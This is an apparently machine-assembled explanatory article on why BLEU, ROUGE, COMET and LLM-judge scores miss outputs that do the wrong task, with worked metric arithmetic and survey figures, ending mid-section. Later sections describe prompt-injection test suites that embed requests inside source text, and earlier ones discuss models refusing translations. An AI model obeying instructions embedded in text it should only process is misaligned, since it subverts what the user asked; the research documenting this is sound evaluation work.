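# Why standard quality metrics miss instruction-following failures in generation tasks

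## What automatic quality scores are given and what they were built to measure

Automatic evaluation metrics are programs that assign a number to machine-generated text, so that researchers can compare systems without paying people to read every output. The best known are BLEU, ROUGE and COMET. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to do the scoring. All of these stand in for human judgment of quality. A high score does not necessarily mean that the system did what someone asked, which matters in practice now that a single model will translate, summarize or answer questions on request.

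Suppose a user types "Translate this question into English" and adds the German sentence "Welche Stadt ist die Hauptstadt von Australien?" One model returns "What town is the head city from Australia?" Another returns "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The first is a poor translation. The second is true and in good English, but it answers the question instead of translating it. Someone who needed the question in English would choose the first. Which output scores higher depends on the metric, and first of all on what input the metric receives.

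The *source* is the text the model has to work on, in this case the German sentence. The *instruction* tells the model what to do with the source, including any conditions on the result. The *output* is what the model produces. A *reference* is a correct response to the task, usually written by a person, with which the output is compared. In this case, the reference could be "Which city is the capital of Australia?"

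People who rated machine translation by hand had long judged adequacy, the degree to which a translation keeps the meaning of the source, and fluency, how well it reads. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) trace the pair back to the older terms fidelity and intelligibility, which they call somewhat vaguely specified. Fidelity in that older sense means faithfulness to the source, whereas task fidelity is whether the output performs the instructed operation under the stated conditions.

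On the old scales, the clumsy translation scores well for adequacy and badly for fluency. The answer gets full marks for fluency but should get close to nothing for adequacy, since a statement about Canberra does not keep the meaning of a question. A careful adequacy rating therefore covers much of task fidelity in translation, because the task is largely to keep the meaning in another language. It covers less in other tasks. If the instruction asks for a three-sentence summary, a ten-sentence summary can keep the meaning and read well but still fail to follow the instruction.

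Language quality is also a poor guide to how much of the source's meaning a summary covers. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes a reanalysis of a 2004 summarization evaluation in which the two had almost no correlation, although good language was a precondition for high coverage. The connection between good prose and good content is weaker still for recent models, which nearly always write well. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated summaries on five-point scales. Human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower on coherence than those of two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

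### Three families of score

Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and chrF count the words, word sequences or characters that an output shares with a reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced BLEU as an "automated understudy" to skilled human judges, for use when evaluation needs to be quick or frequent. They intended shared single words to measure adequacy and longer shared runs to measure fluency. ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) applies the same idea to summaries, with more weight on how much of the reference appears in the output. In the Australian example, the answer shares the run "capital of Australia" with the reference, while the clumsy translation shares no run longer than two words, so these metrics may favour the answer.

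Learned metrics are neural networks trained to predict the rating a human would give. COMET is the standard one in translation. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a metric built on a pre-trained multilingual language model that takes in the source, the output and the reference, and returns a quality score. Using a version that doesn't need the reference is called quality estimation. BLEURT and MetricX are similar metrics. BERTScore falls between the two families. It compares the output and reference through a neural network's representations of their words, so synonyms can match, but it wasn't trained on human ratings.

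The newest family is LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to score specified qualities or choose between two outputs. Liu and colleagues, for instance, had five models rate summaries on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, none of which measures whether a summary followed the user's request. A judge's input is whatever the researcher puts in the prompt, which may not include the user's original instruction.

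*BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021) groups metrics by their inputs rather than by how they work, separating those that use a reference from those that use only the source. The following table takes the same approach and adds a column for the instruction.

| Metric | Instruction | Source | Output | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE, chrF | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| BERTScore, BLEURT | No | No | Yes | Yes |
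| COMET | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reference-free COMET | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| LLM judge | Only if the researcher includes it | Usually | Yes | Optional |

BLEU, ROUGE and COMET do not take the instruction as input. Reference-free COMET computes its score from the source and output alone. If the source is a question about Australia's capital, the output "The capital of Australia is Canberra" gets the same score whether the user asked for a translation of the question or an answer to it, even though the output is correct only in the second case. Further training cannot make the scores differ as long as the metric receives the same inputs.

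Metrics that compare an output with a reference capture the instruction indirectly, because the reference is an example of following it. An output that departs from the task will often depart from the reference too, and its score will fall. But nothing in the reference separates the features the instruction required from those the writer happened to choose, and a metric that measures resemblance treats both alike. For example, a reference may have three sentences because the instruction required it or because the writer stopped there.

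Resemblance is also a weak signal. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used three collections in which several people had summarized the same text, and scored each human summary against the others. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average ROUGE-L (a variant that looks for the longest word sequence two texts have in common, gaps allowed) was 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9. The people who wrote these summaries had all done the right task, so a low score alone does not show that a text did the wrong one.

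### Why nobody missed the instruction

For years this omission caused no problems, because BLEU was designed for systems that only translated sentences from one language into another. Given a German question, such a system returned an English question, perhaps with a missing word or broken grammar. The instruction was the same for every sentence in the test set and every system in the comparison, so it could not help distinguish one output from another. The only possible errors were lost meaning and bad English, which are failures of adequacy and fluency. The human judges BLEU stood in for knew what the task was, but they never had to use that knowledge.

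General-purpose language models take the task from the prompt. Liu and colleagues note that such models summarize well even without task-specific fine-tuning (extra training on summaries). The same model will translate the question about Australia or answer it, depending on the words around it. Because the instruction can now vary, a model can fail to follow it. The output can also be in the wrong language. Zouhar and colleagues point out that the language a large model writes in is harder to control, and that COMET has no explicit way to enforce the intended one. The reference translation gives COMET a hint because it is in the right language, but the reference-free version has no such hint.

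Instructions now also include conditions that none of the scores in the first four rows of the table takes as input. For their own experiments, Casola and colleagues asked four language models to summarize news stories in three sentences and other texts in one sentence of at most 380 characters, and to write summaries of at most 75 characters with no formatting. They then scored the results with ROUGE, BLEU, BERTScore and other metrics. BLEU penalizes outputs shorter than the reference, but its calculation doesn't include the 75-character limit.

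The prompt can change what counts as an error. Four of the five summarization prompts that Liu and colleagues used forbade any information absent from the source, while the fifth, for science news, invited explanations of technical terms. An added sentence explaining what a protein is would violate the first four prompts but follow the fifth. When the researchers checked facts against the source alone, human-written summaries scored below the models' average only on the science collection. Their scores recovered once the check drew on outside knowledge. Such knowledge can help show whether an added explanation is true, but whether it belongs in the summary depends on the prompt.

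### How widely the scores are in use

This still matters because the field has moved on from these metrics more slowly than one might guess. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), a meta-analysis of 14,171 papers from four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, gives year-by-year figures for translation. Three open language models extracted the evaluation methods from each paper, and a fourth verified the results. Filtering left 3,334 papers on text generation, 847 of them on machine translation. The share of translation papers using BLEU, which dates from 2002, fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025. COMET, its best-known successor, reached 39.0% in 2025.

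These percentages are approximate. In a sample of 110 papers, the automatic labels agreed with human annotators about 75% of the time on whether a paper used automatic metrics to evaluate generated text, while two human annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. A fall of 27 points is hard to attribute to labeling error, but a difference of two or three points would not mean much.

For summarization, the closest matching figure comes from Casola and colleagues, who surveyed 2023 and 2024 papers from three of the same conferences, ACL, EMNLP and INLG. ROUGE appeared in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%. Both figures are slightly low because some of the papers evaluated no model outputs. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam had earlier found ROUGE in 100% of the 2021 papers that introduced new summarization models, and 69% of those papers used nothing else. The two surveys counted different kinds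 of paper, so the difference between 100% and 79% is not evidence of a decline. At most, they show that ROUGE was universal among new models in 2021 and was still the usual choice three years later.

LLM judges have spread unevenly. In the meta-analysis, more than 40% of papers on dialogue generation used one in 2025, but only 31 translation papers used one across all six years, most of them in the last year. *Summarizing Speech* (2025) reports that judges were the second most used metric in the smaller field of speech summarization by 2025. Casola and colleagues found that when summarization researchers use a judge, they leave out the reference in 66% of cases. The wording of the judge's prompt then matters more, since the prompt may be the only place where the task appears.

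Human evaluators could catch failures that automatic scores miss, but many papers don't use them. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 papers on text generation for evaluation keywords and found that about 55% of those from 2020 to 2025 reported only automatic evaluation. Roughly 30% of recent translation papers included human evaluation, the lowest rate among the major tasks. Among papers with human evaluation, adequacy and fluency are becoming less common as criteria, while the share assessing faithfulness rose from 1.7% in 2015 to 29.8% in 2025. Faithfulness ratings mostly check whether the output contains content that isn't in the source, so they can miss an output that is the wrong kind of text.

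Researchers seldom state what their metrics are meant to measure. Two annotators checked a sample of 50 papers from the meta-analysis for passages that linked a metric to a particular quality. They agreed that such a passage existed for only 21% of the 183 metrics mentioned, and the share was 12% for BLEU and 11% for ROUGE. The stated qualities also varied between papers. BLEU was said to measure coherence in one, content retention in another, and relevance in a third.

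The same study treats instruction following as a separate task and excludes it because it measures "constraint compliance (task success), not text quality". This is a reasonable way to sort papers, and it reflects how the field separates translation and summarization from instruction following, even though a translation request to a general-purpose model is also an instruction. Of the 131 instruction-following papers the study excluded, 41% reported accuracy, 28% reported a win rate against another system, and 16% reported ROUGE, though these groups may overlap.

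## What counts as doing the wrong task

Research on translation and summarization has no settled name for output that does the wrong task. The closest definitions come from work on hallucination, the general term for output that reads plausibly but is false or unfaithful to what the user supplied. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) gives an example close to the Australian one, in which a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, so "hallucination" is an odd word for it. The survey classifies it as instruction inconsistency, separate from false statements and from contradictions of the source.

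*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits that category in two. A task type inconsistency is output that belongs to a different type of task from the one requested. A task requirement inconsistency is output of the right type that misses a requirement such as format, length, subject or tone. It treats getting the source's content wrong as a separate error.

An output has task fidelity if it performs the requested operation on the supplied source and meets every condition in the instruction. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) expresses much the same requirement in terms of sets, where the faithful responses are the subset of all possible responses that satisfy every instruction in the request. A single miss therefore makes a response unfaithful, although the survey allows that some failures are smaller than others. For example, a translation two words over a length limit and a refusal to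 translate are both unfaithful, but the refusal should score lower.

Performing the operation badly still counts as performing it. "What town is the head city from Australia?" is a poor translation, but still a translation. No sharp line separates a very bad attempt from no attempt, and some of the outputs described below are borderline.

### How it differs from other qualities

**Adequacy.** Huang and colleagues describe a model asked to summarize a passage that placed the Nile's origin in the Great Lakes region of central Africa. The model wrote that the river rises in the mountain ranges of central Africa. It did the right task, since it produced a summary, but its adequacy is poor because the content is wrong. Conversely, a German translation of a business letter can keep all of the meaning but use the informal "du" when the user asked for formal address.

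**Fluency.** The clumsy question about the "head city" has task fidelity without fluency, and the reply about Canberra has fluency without task fidelity.

A factually accurate output can still fail the task. The correct English translation of "Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Sydney" is "The capital of Australia is Sydney," which is false. A model that writes "Canberra" instead of "Sydney" has produced a true sentence but failed to translate the source.

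Suppose someone asks for a Portuguese translation of a letter to a landlord in Madrid. A Portuguese version follows the instruction, but a Spanish version would probably be more helpful.

### Ways to fail

The following table applies the definition to the German question about Australia's capital, with an instruction to translate it into English.

| Failure | Example of an output |
|---|---|
| Different operation | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." |
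| Wrong language | "Quelle ville est la capitale de l'Australie ?" |
| Copied source | "Welche Stadt ist die Hauptstadt von Australien?" |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't translate this text." |
| Added commentary or alternatives | "Which city is the capital of Australia? Note: 'What city' is also possible." |
| Empty output | (nothing) |
| Broken constraint | "Which city is the capital of Australia?", when the instruction allowed six words |

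The fifth row is a failure only if the instruction asked for a single translation and nothing else.

Researchers have recorded cases of all of these. *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) reports that QwQ, a model that reasons at length before replying, often explained the source sentence instead of translating it. In one case, even the text under the heading "Final Translation" was an explanation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a related failure in summarization, where a model that should summarize the article at a given location summarizes a different stretch of text. This also counts as doing the wrong task, even though the model does produce a summary.

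*Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) counts copied text as invalid output. LLaMAX3 Alpaca returned one English sentence unchanged as its German translation, and it left half of another in English when translating into Czech. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote Sorani Kurdish when the prompt asked for Kurmanji, which uses a different script. Failures can also be much smaller. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the example of an instruction failure is a response whose whitespace broke the instruction.

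How often a model adds commentary depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, tried three prompts on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 examples per pair. The barest prompt gave the names of the two languages and the source text, without the word "translate". The second asked for a translation, and the third also told the model to output only the target text. A rule-based check counted an output as clean if it contained no explanatory text and was in the right language. For gemma-3-27b-it, an open model from Google, 2.68% of outputs were clean with the bare prompt, 0.27% with the plain request and 96.76% with the strict one.

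The check still flagged roughly 3% of outputs under the strict prompt, and some of these were probably fine, because it searches for words such as "explanation" and "analysis" that also occur in ordinary translations. But a false-alarm rate of that size cannot explain a jump of more than 90 points. A note about word choice breaks a stated condition of the strict prompt, but the plain request doesn't rule one out, so on a literal reading the model has done what the user asked. This complicates evaluation, because the reference contains no such notes under either prompt.

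### Hard cases

Models often offer several translations when the source is short and ambiguous. The English word "light" could be "Licht", "leicht" or "hell" in German, depending on whether it refers to a lamp, a suitcase or a room. A model that gives all three and explains when to use each has performed the task if the instruction sets no limit, and a chat user may well prefer this to a guess. But if the instruction asks for one translation to paste into a subtitle file, the same output breaks that condition.

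An instruction can also set a condition by example. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected cases from WMT 2024, the main machine translation competition. Asked to translate "more miniature stuff" into German, Gemini 1.5 Pro offered both "mehr Miniaturkram" and "mehr Miniatursachen" and explained the difference in tone. The competition's prompt included three worked examples, each answered with a bare translation, though it did not say "one translation only". The examples seem enough to set that condition, so Gemini's output was a mild failure.

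Refusals on copyright grounds are another difficult case. When asked to translate a line of dialogue into German, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied, in German, that it could not translate direct quotes or song lyrics because they might be under copyright, and offered a summary or paraphrase instead. By the definition this is a failure, because the user asked for a translation and did not get one. Huang and colleagues, however, count only unintended deviations as instruction inconsistency and exclude those that serve safety guidelines. This makes sense in a catalogue of model defects, but it is less useful for testing a metric, because a refusal is not a translation whether or not it is justified.

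Some inputs contain nothing to translate. Given a web address to translate into Ukrainian, Mistral Large output an explanation in Ukrainian that the link contained no text to translate. The right output was presumably the address itself, even though copying the source is normally a failure.

The source may also contain an instruction. If a user asks for a Spanish translation of "Summarize this article in three sentences", the correct output is "Resume este artículo en tres frases". The sentence about summarizing is content to translate, and a model that replies by asking for the article has followed the wrong instruction. Treating such a sentence as content is harder than it sounds because the model receives the instruction and the source as one stretch of text. Xu and colleagues merge the two in the input to their error detector because, they say, people often do not distinguish them.

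Models can make the opposite mistake and treat the instruction as source text. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), researchers scrambled the spelling of translation prompts until people could hardly read them. The models still frequently produced valid translations, but they often also copied the scrambled prompt or tried to translate or repair it. Sometimes they gave no translation and asked for clarification, which seems reasonable when the instruction is unreadable.

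### Unfair penalty or real failure

At WMT 2024, the standard scores did fall when models refused or added commentary, and Briakou and colleagues argued that they fell too far. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the competition's official outputs from eight language models in eight languages for refusal, multiple translations or added commentary. A manual check found that about 90% of the flagged outputs were labeled correctly, which leaves open how many cases the labeling missed. The researchers then dropped every source segment on which any of the eight models had refused or added something, and ranked the models again. This removed 5% of segments for German and up to 13% for Czech.

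MetricX, the learned metric they used, gives lower scores to better translations. Gemini 1.5 Pro was in the top group (the models that statistical tests could not separate from the best) for two of the eight languages on the full data and for six after the removal. Human error scores also improved. In German, Gemini's fell from 2.20 to 1.36 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.28 to 1.56. Gemini's rise to the top group in German is less meaningful than the drop in its score, because five of the seven models with human ratings ended up in that group.

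Removing only 5% of segments lowered Gemini's average error score from 2.20 to 1.36, which is a large change. If every segment counted equally, Gemini's outputs on the removed segments averaged about 18 error points, while GPT-4's averaged about 1.4. The same rough arithmetic on the German MetricX scores gives about 6.5 for Gemini and 1.6 for GPT-4. Gemini therefore scored worse than GPT-4 on these segments in both the human ratings and MetricX, but the gap was much wider in the human ratings.

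The human ratings were also inconsistent. Under the protocol, annotators mark each error and assign it a category and a penalty. They put the verbose German outputs in various categories, most often addition, omission and non-translation. Penalties in these categories range from 5 to 25 points, so similar behavior could receive a penalty five times as large in one segment as in another.

Briakou and colleagues conclude that evaluations that ignore verbosity unfairly penalize the more verbose models. (All four worked at Google, whose own model gained most from removing the verbose outputs.) This seems right for some outputs. Of the outputs with commentary, 83% offered several translations, so the reader usually had something usable, and scoring the whole text as one bad translation is misleading. The conclusion is much harder to accept for refusals, the most common form of verbosity, because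 they leave the user without a translation. Dropping refused segments gives a useful measure of how well the model translates when it does translate, but not of how well it did the job. Briakou and colleagues call refusal the most immediate and challenging case and leave its treatment to future evaluations.

The removal could also have taken out the hardest segments, which would improve every model's scores. There is little sign of this in the German human scores. GPT-4, which almost always just translated, went from 1.58 to 1.59, so the removed segments were no harder than average for it. The Hindi MetricX scores are slightly less reassuring, since GPT-4's improved from 2.61 to 2.53. The mix of texts changed too, because 68% of refusals came from social media and only 3% from news.

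### Refusals and blanks in newer models

These systems are old, and refusal may now be less of a problem in widely spoken languages. Bansal and colleagues tested five newer language models, along with Google's and Microsoft's translation services, on 2,100 pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages. Refusals and blank outputs occurred almost only with three African languages, Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde, where they could be very common even though the prompt asked for a one-line translation without explanations.

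| Translating from English | Claude Haiku 4.5, refusals | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, blank outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Into Dinka | 45% | 55% |
| Into Kanuri | 37% | 79% |
| Into Nigerian Fulfulde | 4% | 4% |

When Claude refused, it typically said that it lacked reliable knowledge of the language. These refusals fail the task, but for an aid worker they may be better than some of the translations other models produced. Gemini turned a Dinka sentence about antiseptic soap into one saying that people should be killed immediately. GPT-4o translated the Nigerian Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." That output is in the right language and reads like a translation, but it has almost nothing to do with the source, so it is hard to say whether it is a very bad translation or not a translation at all.

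OpenAI's content filters also caused blank outputs, blocking about 18% of the sentences from Luganda into English and 27% or 28% of those from Lingala, depending on the model. Bansal and colleagues scored these as empty outputs because the user receives no translation. They also kept the other failures in the scores, whereas Briakou and colleagues excluded them.

Whether blocked sentences are counted can change a system's rating. GPT-5.4 scored 28.49 BLEU on Luganda-to-English translation with the blocked sentences counted and 34.72 without them. The researchers call a system usable if it scores at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++, and borderline if it passes only one of these thresholds. GPT-5.4 passes the chrF++ threshold either way, so counting the blocked sentences lowers its rating from usable to borderline. The lower score is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to rely on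 the system in an emergency.

### The argument, premise by premise

Refusals and blanks are fairly easy for a score to mark down, since they have little in common with a translation. The outputs more likely to get through are fluent, on topic and about the right length, like the reply about Canberra. The argument that standard scores can miss them has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A score responds only to the inputs of the metric.
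2. Most metrics in common use do not take the instruction as an input.
3. If a metric uses a reference, the instruction can affect the score through the reference, but the reference carries the task only implicitly.
4. Wrong-task outputs often share content with the reference, because both respond to the same source.
5. So a wrong-task output can score well, and may even score higher than a poor but genuine attempt at the task.

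The first two premises follow from how the metrics are built. LLM judges are the exception when the researcher includes the instruction in the judge's prompt.

The fourth premise is an empirical claim that does not always hold. In the example from Huang and colleagues, the reference would be a Spanish question, and the English reply about Paris shares hardly any words with it. The reply about Canberra shares more words with its reference because both are in the same language. The conclusion is only that such outputs *can* score well, and how often they do will vary with the metric and the task.

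The main objection is that a reference already shows what the task is, because whoever wrote it followed the instruction. If the task is to translate a question, the reference is a question in the right language, without commentary. An output that does something else should lose points for differing from it. The drop in Gemini's MetricX scores at WMT 2024 gives this objection some support.

The objection does not apply to reference-free metrics. For reference-based metrics, it holds only if doing the wrong task lowers an output's score more than the ordinary differences between two correct responses do. Those differences can be large, as the low ROUGE-L scores between human summaries of the same text suggest.

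## Word-overlap metrics: how an answer can outscore a translation

BLEU and ROUGE are simple enough to compute by hand, so we can check whether an answer loses more points than a translation worded slightly differently from the reference. In one published example, the two lose almost the same amount.

### The formulas

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, it takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

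pₙ = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the output

An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Papineni and colleagues call this clipping and illustrate it with the output "the the the the the the the". All seven words occur in the reference "The cat is on the mat", but "the" occurs there only twice, so p₁ is 2/7 instead of 7/7.

On its own, this formula would favor very short outputs. The two-word output "of the" could match a long reference perfectly. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length of the output, c, and the length of the reference, r:

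BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by the penalty:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Because the shares are multiplied together, a single share of zero makes the whole score zero. For a test set, the program totals the matches and lengths across all sentences, then applies the formula once. Scores run from 0 to 1, and researchers usually multiply them by 100. Good translations score far below the maximum. In the original experiments, a human translator scored 34.7 against four references and 25.7 against two on 40 news stories.

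ROUGE turns the first fraction around. As Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), defined it, the denominator is the reference:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference

This is recall, the share of the reference that appears in the output, whereas pₙ is precision, the share of the output that appears in the reference. ROUGE-1 uses single words. Many papers now report the F score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R).

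ROUGE-L uses the length of the longest shared word sequence, gaps allowed, known as the longest common subsequence (LCS). For a reference of m words and an output of n words:

R = LCS ÷ m, P = LCS ÷ n, F = (1 + β²)RP ÷ (R + β²P)

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. At β = 1 the formula is the ordinary F score, and at very large values only recall matters. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". With β = 1, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5 even though it reverses who killed whom, because two of its four words, "the gunman", appear in the same order in the reference.

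### An answer about banned films

*Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024) tests whether models translate questions or answer them. In its example, the reference translation is "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" A good translation reads "What are some films still banned in Australia for offensiveness?" A failed one answers the question: "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive." The paper gives BLEU scores of 23 for the good translation and 39 for the answer.

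Here is the calculation with each punctuation mark counted as a separate word, which makes the reference 12 words long.

| | Good translation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Two-word runs | 6 of 10 | 5 of 9 |
| Three-word runs | 4 of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| Four-word runs | 2 of 8 | 3 of 7 |
| Geometric mean | 0.483 | 0.556 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.913 | 0.819 |
| BLEU | 44 | 45 |

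The answer scores about one point higher than the translation. It matches better on long runs of words because it repeats "banned in Australia for being offensive" word for word, but the brevity penalty removes most of that lead.

Splitting the text only at spaces, so that "offensive?" and "offensive." count as different words, gives BLEU scores of 48 for the translation and 39 for the answer. The answer's score matches the published one, but neither method gives the published 23 for the translation, so the published 16-point gap in the answer's favor is unreliable. It is safer to conclude that BLEU barely separates the two outputs and that their order depends on whether the program splits off a question mark.

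A sound translation can lose 56 points out of 100 because replacing a single word can break many matches. Changing only "movies" to "films" would have lowered the score to 73. A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to ten n-grams of up to four words (one single word, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four), and replacing it breaks all of them. The first or last word belongs to only four. In English, questions and statements differ largely in their opening words and final punctuation mark, where a mismatch breaks the fewest n-grams. A synonym in the middle therefore loses more than twice as many matches as the wrong punctuation mark at the end.

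ROUGE gives similar results. Programs that compute it normally ignore punctuation, which leaves 11 words in the reference, 10 in the translation and 9 in the answer.

| | Good translation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, recall | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE-1, F score | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-L, F score | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Each output shares eight words with the reference, so they tie on recall, but the answer has a higher F score because it is shorter. ROUGE-L ranks the translation first. The reference has "are" before "movies" and the answer reverses them, so only one of the two words can count. The change from question to statement therefore lowers the match by one word, but a translation that reordered a phrase for stylistic reasons would lose just as much.

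The same arithmetic applies to the question about Australia's capital, with "Which city is the capital of Australia?" as the reference. The table uses the original form of BLEU, which ignores capitalization.

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 F | ROUGE-L F |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which city is the capital of Australia? Note: 'What city' is also possible." | 39 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "What town is the head city from Australia?" | 0 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
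| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 38 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The clumsy translation scores zero on BLEU because it shares no run of three words with the reference. That zero is partly an artifact, since programs that score single sentences usually replace counts of zero with small numbers, and many treat capital and lowercase letters as different. With a common version of both settings, the answer still scores higher, at about 23 to the clumsy translation's 14. Under the original formula, the answer scores within two points of a perfect translation with a note attached.

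These examples favor the answer in one respect, because it is a full sentence that repeats the question's wording. The one-word answer "Canberra" would share no words with the reference and score zero on all three metrics.

### From single sentences to test sets

A fair test of BLEU needs many sentences. Papineni and colleagues wrote that the score needs to match human judgment only on average over a test set, and that it will often disagree on individual sentences. In their example, BLEU heavily penalizes the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" if all the references read "economy of East Asia". They argued that such mismatches affect every system alike and cancel out when systems are compared.

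This is a good argument about word choice, but it works less well for outputs that do the wrong task, because one system may answer most of the questions it was given to translate while another answers none. Averaging over many sentences evens out chance differences in wording. If answers tend to share words with the reference, averaging does not remove that tendency. The best evidence on how much of it remains comes from two connected studies.

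Sun and Miceli-Barone started from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions that tests whether models answer truthfully. To translate the questions into German, French, Romanian and Russian, they used mBART-50, a model trained specifically for translation, because it doesn't tend to answer questions it should translate. After removing bad translations by hand, they gave six families of language models the plain questions and a version of each question with an added request to answer it. Researchers call it prompt injection when a system follows an instruction contained in text it should only process.

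BLEU was not sensitive enough for the researchers' purpose, so they counted how many outputs ended in a question mark, as every reference translation did. For plain questions, the average across all models was 90% from German into English and 73% from English into German. With the added request, the figures fell to 63% and 49%. Models were more likely to answer questions written in English, and sometimes did so even when not asked to. The researchers suggest that text in the language a model knows best is a stronger distraction.

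A question can pass the question-mark count even if it is nonsensical or in the wrong language. When Llama 2, an open model from Meta, translated out of English without an example to follow, it often scored well on the count, but its BLEU scores stayed under 10. The researchers read the outputs and found that Llama 2 was repeating the English question. These copies scored low on BLEU because an English sentence has few words in common with a German or Russian reference. The average question-mark scores for translation out of English are therefore too high, since they include these copies as successes.

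The count also erred in the opposite direction by treating blank outputs as answers. Two older model families, T5 and FLAN-T5, sometimes produced only blank space when translating into German.

The problem also occurs outside research models. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, in early 2026 users who added an English instruction got Google Translate to answer questions instead of translating them.

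### The WMT 2024 test suite

In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) then repeated the test on systems from that year's main translation competition. They covered all the competition's language pairs, using plain questions and five ways of embedding a request to answer. The simplest put a direct request before the question. The correct output was always a translation of the whole input, including any request. The reference translations came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

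Because the study needed to know what each output was, it used several detectors alongside BLEU and chrF++, a metric that counts shared runs of characters as well as words:

- The question-mark count from the earlier study, adjusted for closing quotation marks and Chinese punctuation.
- A similarity contest. A program computed each output's BLEU score against the reference translation and against the known answers to the question, which TruthfulQA supplies. The output passed if it was closer to the translation. A second version of the contest used chrF++.
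- Language identification, which checked that the output was in the requested language.
- A classifier. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, labeled each output as a translation, an answer or something else.

The table gives averages over all language pairs for plain questions and for questions with a direct request.

| Systems | Input | BLEU | Ends in question mark | Labeled translation | Labeled answer |
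|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | Plain | 43.7 | 98% | 92% | 6% |
| | With request | 17.5 | 62% | 48% | 46% |
| Language models adapted to translation | Plain | 50.0 | 98% | 93% | 6% |
| | With request | 26.4 | 95% | 65% | 26% |
| Commercial translation services | Plain | 42.9 | 100% | 91% | 7% |
| | With request | 34.3 | 94% | 76% | 14% |
| Other competition entries | Plain | 24.6 | 78% | 62% | 6% |
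| | With request | 16.5 | 72% | 40% | 22% |
| Average of all types | Plain | 40.3 | 94% | 85% | 6% |
| | With request | 23.7 | 81% | 57% | 27% |

For general-purpose models, BLEU fell by 26 points while the share of outputs that answered instead of translating rose from 6% to 46%. This drop appears to support the objection that references are enough to catch the failure.

It is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the answers, because the two conditions have different references. The reference for a plain question is its translation, but when a request is added, the reference also includes the translated request. A system that translated the question and left out the request would lose points without having answered anything, because its output would miss a good part of the reference and be penalized for brevity. A request that is awkward to translate could also lower the score of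 a system that translated everything.

Different failures can also produce the same BLEU score. The other competition entries scored about 24 on plain questions, where the classifier labeled 6% of outputs as answers. The average system also scored about 24 when the input contained a request, but there 27% of outputs were labeled as answers. The first group included some very poor translation systems, three of which produced almost nothing usable in Russian. A researcher who saw only this score could not tell a system that translates badly from one that translates well but often answers instead.

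The 6% is probably mostly false alarms, because it hardly varies between types of system and is no lower for commercial services, which one would not expect to answer plain questions. The classifier seems to have been even less reliable on inputs with a request. In the English-to-Russian test with a direct request, it labeled 19% of the outputs from the commercial service ONLINE-B as answers. But 99% of that service's outputs were closer to the reference translation than to any known answer, and more than 99% ended in a question mark.

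The conflict was worse when the source contained a short translation exercise before the request. In Russian, ONLINE-B scored 62 BLEU, passed the similarity contest every time and always produced output in the right language, yet the classifier labeled 65% of its outputs as answers and fewer than 1% as translations. Miceli-Barone and Sun acknowledge that even the GPT-4-based evaluation makes mistakes and that no single detector always works. They did not check the results with human annotators.

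### Two systems, one score

Comparing systems on the same inputs and references avoids the problem of changing references. The next table does this for English-to-Russian translation with a direct request. IKUN and IOL_Research are language models that teams adapted for the competition.

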